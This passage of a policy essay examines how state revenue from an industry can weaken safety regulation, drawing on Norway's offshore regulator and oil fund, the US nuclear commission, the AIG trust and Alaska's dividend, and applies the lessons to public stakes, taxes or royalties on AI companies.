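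Suppose a safety inspector orders $100 million of repairs on a field that the state owns 30% directly and Equinor owns 70%. The state pays $30 million as a direct owner. Equinor pays $70 million but saves $54.6 million in tax, and the state bears 67% of the remaining $15.4 million through its shares. In total, the state bears about $95 million and Equinor's private shareholders bear the other $5 million. The finance ministry therefore has a strong financial reason to resist the repairs, even though the company has little.

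In 1972 Norway's parliament divided responsibility for oil between two new bodies, according to *Our history*, published by the offshore safety regulator, Havtil. A state oil company, Statoil (now Equinor), would look after the state's commercial interests, and a Petroleum Directorate would advise the government and supervise the companies. In March 1980 the floating platform Alexander L. Kielland capsized, killing 123 people. Five years later the government put the directorate in charge of coordinating the many agencies that inspected platforms. In 2004 it moved the directorate's safety staff into a separate agency, the Petroleum Safety Authority, which became Havtil in 2024.

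The 2004 split changed less than it might seem, because the safety staff and the staff who managed the oil already reported to different ministers.

| Period | Who supervised safety | Minister responsible for safety | Minister responsible for oil production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2004 | A division of the Petroleum Directorate | Labour | Petroleum |
| 2004 to May 2023 | A separate safety agency | Labour | Petroleum |
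| Since May 2023 | The same separate agency | Petroleum (now Energy) | The same minister |

Norway's safety record is good. Havtil's *RNNP 2025 press release* (2026), on its yearly risk survey, reports that no accident killed anyone offshore in 2025, though a worker died at the Mongstad plant on land. Companies reported 34 offshore incidents that could have become major accidents, and the number has been stable since 2013. But the backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed installations nearly doubled in a year, and more than 40% of workers thought poor maintenance had made them less safe.

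The main criticism of the regulator is that it trusts companies too much. Norway's Office of the Auditor General (2019), in *The Office of the Auditor General's investigation of the PSA's follow-up*, examined its work from 2013 to 2017. One case was Goliat, an Arctic oil platform run by the Italian company Eni. Inspectors had repeatedly found that Eni did not control equipment that could ignite gas. The regulator made control of this equipment a condition for starting production, then accepted Eni's assurance that it had fixed the problem, although it had not. Production started in 2016, and the regulator stopped it only in autumn 2017, after someone reported concerns about the electrical system. That was the only time in the period that it suspended a company's operations, and it had never fined one.

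Equinor got similar treatment after five serious incidents between 2004 and 2016. The incidents had many of the same causes, and each time the regulator ordered the company to learn from them. Equinor's own investigation of the last one, on the drilling rig Songa Endurance, found that financial concerns had taken precedence over safety. A union at Equinor accused the regulator of siding with employers during the fall in oil prices and called for a new director, according to Petro.no's *Safe mener Ptil-direktøren må gå av*.

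State ownership does not explain this leniency well, because the regulator trusted Eni as readily as Equinor. A wish to protect revenue could explain it, since both companies pay the 78% tax. So could the Norwegian system, in which companies are responsible for their own safety and the regulator checks their management rather than their equipment. The auditors blamed that system. Their report also shows that a separate agency can have all the powers it needs and still not use them.

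According to NewsInEnglish.no's *Auditor slams oil safety regulator* (2019), the labour minister, who was responsible for the regulator, responded to the audit by asking the regulator to be tougher, while the oil minister said the installations were generally safe and the companies cared about safety. Four years later the government moved the regulator to the oil minister's department. In Havtil's *Petroleum and energy minister takes charge of PSA*, the prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said the move was for the security of oil and gas installations, which Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made possible targets. The regulator kept all its powers.

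The move did change who decides appeals. At a June 2023 meeting of the Safety Forum, where companies, unions and officials discuss offshore safety, some members were surprised by the decision, and a senior official confirmed that the petroleum ministry would now decide appeals in working-environment cases (Havtil, *Møtereferat*, 2023). A company that objects to a working-environment order can therefore appeal to the minister responsible for maintaining oil production.

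Havtil still criticises the state's own company in public. In September 2026 it reported on Equinor's gas plant at Hammerfest, where workers had been exposed to chemicals. It found low exposure but a culture of fear and poor risk management, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Havtilsynet om Melkøya-gransking* (2026). Offshore Engineer's *Hammerfest LNG Probe Highlights Working Environment Challenges* (2026) reports that it also listed four rule breaches. Such a list does Equinor little harm, though. An order to stop production against the energy minister's wishes would be a better test of the new arrangement.

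Norway's division of roles does not suit every country. Thurber, Hults and Heller, in *Exporting the 'Norwegian Model'*, compared ten oil-producing countries and found that separating the state's roles worked where officials were competent and political parties competed for power. Countries with weak institutions sometimes did better by keeping those roles in a single body. They measured the oil sector's performance, not its safety, but competence matters for safety too. A new AI agency with few engineers would depend on whichever department employed the engineers it lacked.

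### Nuclear power, AIG and the OECD's advice

The United States separated the promotion of nuclear power from its safety regulation in 1974. The Atomic Energy Commission had developed reactors, encouraged power companies to build them and decided whether they were safe. In the early 1970s some of its scientists complained that it played down doubts about emergency cooling systems. Congress abolished the commission and gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), while research went to a body that later became part of the Department of Energy.

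The NRC started in January 1975 with the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, President Carter's commission of inquiry found that some of the old agency's promotional attitude had survived four years of separation. The case is also evidence that a conflict of interest can exist without a financial stake, because the Atomic Energy Commission received no share of the power companies' sales.

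The Federal Reserve tried a different kind of separation with AIG, the insurer it rescued in 2008. In January 2009 it put the government's controlling stake in a trust, so that the central bank would not be lender and owner at once. Three trustees, one of them a former senior official of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, voted the shares for the benefit of the Treasury. Two months later AIG paid $165 million in bonuses to staff in the division that had caused its losses. Voters blamed the Treasury and the Federal Reserve even though the trust held the shares, and the House of Representatives voted to tax such bonuses at 90%. The trust ended in January 2011, when the Treasury took the shares directly.

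The OECD turned the idea into general advice in its *Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises*, first published in 2005 and last revised in 2024. The guidelines recommend that governments separate the ownership of companies from the regulation of their markets, and that state-owned companies follow the same laws as their rivals. They are voluntary and meant for companies that a state controls, so a 5% stake in an AI developer would largely fall outside them.

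The US Commerce Department already combines ownership with regulation. It took the Intel shares, and it also licenses chip exports. Wilkins and Tucker, who favour public stakes, complain that public debate played little or no role in the administration's purchases.

Moving AI shares to a trust would be simple, but trustees barred from talking to the regulator could not pass on what they learned about a dangerous model from sitting on a company's board. A better rule would require trustees to report safety information to the regulator but bar the regulator from discussing pending decisions with them. Separation adds less for a tax or royalty, because tax collectors do not normally license products. In that case, the ministers who spend the money have the conflict of interest.

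### A fund that owns a little of everything

Norway puts its petroleum income into a sovereign wealth fund, the Government Pension Fund Global, which was worth 22,683 billion kroner, or about $2.4 trillion, at the end of June 2026 (Norges Bank Investment Management, *The investments*, 2026). Lie's *Learning by Failing*, a history of the fund, presents this design as a response to earlier mistakes in handling oil money.

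The fund invests only abroad. Investing that much at home would push up wages, prices and the krone, making other Norwegian exporters less competitive. Norwegian companies also tend to suffer when the oil price falls, so foreign shares spread the risk. A fund that could buy domestic shares would also face constant requests to rescue local employers. The fund may hold at most 10% of a company's votes and owns on average 1.5% of every listed company in the world, according to The Standard's *Norway wealth fund posts record US184b profit in H1*.

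The table compares two hypothetical funds of $100 billion. One has the same mix of investments as Norway's fund, with 2.5% of its money in each of four AI companies, close to the share that Norway's fund has in Nvidia. The other has 25% in each of the same four companies.

| Event | Loss of the fund that invests like Norway's | Loss of the fund with four AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four loses half its value | $1.25 billion | $12.5 billion |
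| All four lose half their value | $5 billion | $50 billion |
| Investors lose faith in AI and shares fall worldwide | About $35 billion | Probably more than $53 billion |

The last row comes from Norges Bank Investment Management's *Stress testing*, which estimated what such an "AI correction" would have done to the fund at the end of 2025. Shares would fall 53%, bonds would gain 10%, and the whole fund would lose 35%. Diversification protects a state well against the failure of one company, but much less against a collapse of the industry, because so many of the largest companies now depend on AI. Norges Bank's *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index* (2026), a letter from the central bank to the finance ministry, still advises against limits on any company or sector. The bank argues that a limit could make the fund miss the best returns and would not match the risk,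 which spans many sectors.

A diversified owner also gains from safety rules that protect other companies. The testing rule in the earlier example cost a developer $4 billion of profit but saved other businesses $5 billion in cyberattacks. Ignoring tax, a fund that owned 1.5% of every company would gain $15 million from it, while a fund that held only the developer would lose money.

The fund also changes when the government feels a loss. Norway's fiscal rule lets ministers spend about 3% of the fund a year. The Norwegian Tax Administration's *Instalment Tax 2026* (2026) put petroleum tax for 2026 at 417 billion kroner, up 74 billion from 2025. Under the rule, the extra 74 billion allows only about 2.2 billion more spending a year. A fall of the same size would barely affect the next budget, so a minister has less reason to worry when an inspector closes a field. The country would still be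 74 billion kroner poorer, however, and a finance ministry that plans for decades would count the whole loss.

A state could treat an AI royalty the same way. If a safety rule cut the $5 billion of receipts by a tenth, a government that spends the money at once would have to replace $500 million. A government that saves it and spends 3% of the fund each year would have to replace $15 million a year. Saving the receipts is probably the easiest way to weaken the pressure that a royalty puts on a regulator, and it works for taxes too.

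This approach works less well for shares. Norwegian officials have little influence over the value of Nvidia or Apple, but the United States regulates most of the companies that such a fund would buy, since American companies make up more than half the value of the world's stock markets. The US government could avoid this conflict of interest by selling its AI shares and buying foreign ones, but it would give up its votes and its share in later gains from AI. Prospect adds that economists warn the US government would have to borrow the money for a fund because it runs a deficit. Taking shares from companies as a tax would avoid this problem, although the government could also use those shares to pay down debt.

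Even Norway's fund has an interest in particular companies. Its ethical rules require it to sell shares in companies that contribute to serious abuses. In November 2025 parliament suspended decisions to exclude companies, after the government warned that the rules might force the fund to sell large American technology companies that supply Israel. These companies had become too large a part of the fund for the government to risk losing them. The suspension still applied in the first half of 2026, when the fund made no new exclusions and relied on talks with companies, shareholder votes and sales on grounds of financial risk, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *GPFG half-year results 2026* (2026).

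### Alaska's dividend

Alaska's constitution requires the state to put at least 25% of its mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests in shares, bonds and property around the world. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend. By the end of 2025 the fund had earned $114.5 billion, of which $51.4 billion had gone to dividends and state services, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Releases the 2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026).

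A dividend could make a whole population lenient towards an industry. If every voter received a cheque that grew with oil production, a politician who closed an unsafe field would be cutting everyone's income. In Alaska the formal link between production and the dividend is weak. If new drilling brought in another $100 million of royalties in a year, $25 million would go into the fund. The state withdraws 5% of the fund's average value each year, so the new money would add $1.25 million to the yearly withdrawal, or about $2 for each of 650,000 recipients. If the state simply handed out the $100 million, each person would get about $154.

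But lawmakers can restore the link through the budget. The withdrawal now provides more than 60% of the state's unrestricted revenue, and oil provides much of the rest, according to Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska Celebrates the Permanent Fund’s First 50 Years* (2026). Legislators divide the total between public services and dividends, so higher oil revenue leaves more for dividends. In 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised oil prices, they approved $3,284 a person, which Juneau Empire's *This year’s official Permanent Fund dividend* called one of the highest in state history.

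| Year | Dividend per person | State election that year? |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $1,114 | No |
| 2022 | $3,284 | Yes |
| 2023 | $1,312 | No |
| 2024 | $1,702 | Yes |
| 2025 | $1,000 | No |
| 2026 | $1,200 | Yes |

The 2025 dividend of $1,000 was the smallest ever after inflation, although the governor had proposed about $3,900 (KMXT, *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000*, 2025). It cost $685 million, more than any state department except education and health, according to Juneau Empire's *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025), which also reports a pattern of larger payments in election years. The 2026 figure includes $200 of energy relief (Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division).

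Votes on oil taxes are the most direct evidence of whether the dividend makes Alaskans favour the industry. In 2013 the legislature cut the tax on oil production when prices were high. Opponents forced a referendum in August 2014, and about 53% of voters chose to keep the cut. Oil companies spent millions of dollars on the campaign and argued that lower taxes would increase production. In 2020 about 58% of voters rejected a proposal to raise taxes on the largest fields.

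The dividend does not explain these results, which are often taken as a sign that Alaskans side with the oil industry. Production tax goes to the state's ordinary budget, not the fund, and in 2014 the dividend was calculated from the fund's earnings, so someone who cared only about the cheque had no reason to vote either way. By 2020 dividends and public services drew on the same money, so that voter should have wanted higher oil taxes. Jobs and the companies' campaigns are better explanations, and voters in Texas and North Dakota support drilling without any dividend.

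Alaskans do defend the payment. In a 1999 advisory vote, about 83% opposed spending some of the fund's earnings on government. In a 2017 telephone survey for the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for cash payments, about two-thirds said they would rather pay a state income tax than lose the dividend. Alaska has had no income tax since 1980. Econometric studies of the dividend have looked mainly at work. The best known, by Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu, found no fall in overall employment but did not cover drilling. There is therefore little evidence here that a dividend builds public support for an industry, though Alaska may be a weak test because its dividend is small and comes mostly from past oil revenue.

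An AI dividend could be much larger and more closely tied to current companies. The table assumes 340 million Americans, AI sales of $100 billion a year, and a safety rule that cuts both the industry's sales and its share prices by 10%.

| Source of the yearly payment | Payment per person | Cut caused by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A 5% royalty, paid out at once | $14.71 | $1.47 |
| The same royalty saved in a world fund that pays out 5%, after one year | $0.74 | $0.07 |
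| 5% of the value of a half share in AI companies worth $14 trillion | $1,029 | $103 |

A payment of $1.47 would not decide anyone's vote, but $103 a person, or more than $400 for a family of four, is large enough for an AI company to cite in an advertisement against the rule. The payment Senator Sanders has in mind belongs in the bottom row. Alaska's experience is a poor guide to it because Alaska's fund is not made up of shares in the oil companies the state regulates.

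### The ministers above

All three designs leave the same people in charge. A finance minister receives the tax whichever agency collects it, and a president or parliament can change the rules of a fund or dividend. Norway's government put its safety regulator under the oil minister without changing the regulator's powers. In the United States, the Interior Department broke up the Minerals Management Service after the 2010 oil spill, and in 2026 it recombined the leasing and safety agencies that had replaced the Service.

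The NRC has lasted longer because Congress created it by law, but that did not protect it from presidential pressure. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to rewrite its rules, and in June he dismissed one of its commissioners. Supporters of nuclear power had long argued that the agency was too slow, and they may be right. But the order came from a president who wanted many more reactors, and Congress had tried to remove that kind of pressure in 1974.

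Alaska's fund has been more secure than its dividend because it has stronger legal protection. The constitution protects the money that the state has paid into the fund, and no legislature has spent it in 50 years. But only an ordinary law set the dividend formula. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of that year's dividend to save money, and in 2017 the state's Supreme Court ruled that the dividend had to compete for funding like any other spending. Lawmakers have chosen the amount ever since.

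Protecting an AI claim in the same way would take a constitutional amendment, which is very unlikely. An ordinary law could still make interference slower and more visible. It could send AI taxes and royalties to a fund that invests worldwide, fix the yearly payout as a percentage of the fund's value, and give the safety regulator a guaranteed budget. A later government would then need a vote in Congress to take the money early. The law would do little to stop a president from pressuring the regulator informally, and a public stake with voting rights would give the president a second channel of influence.
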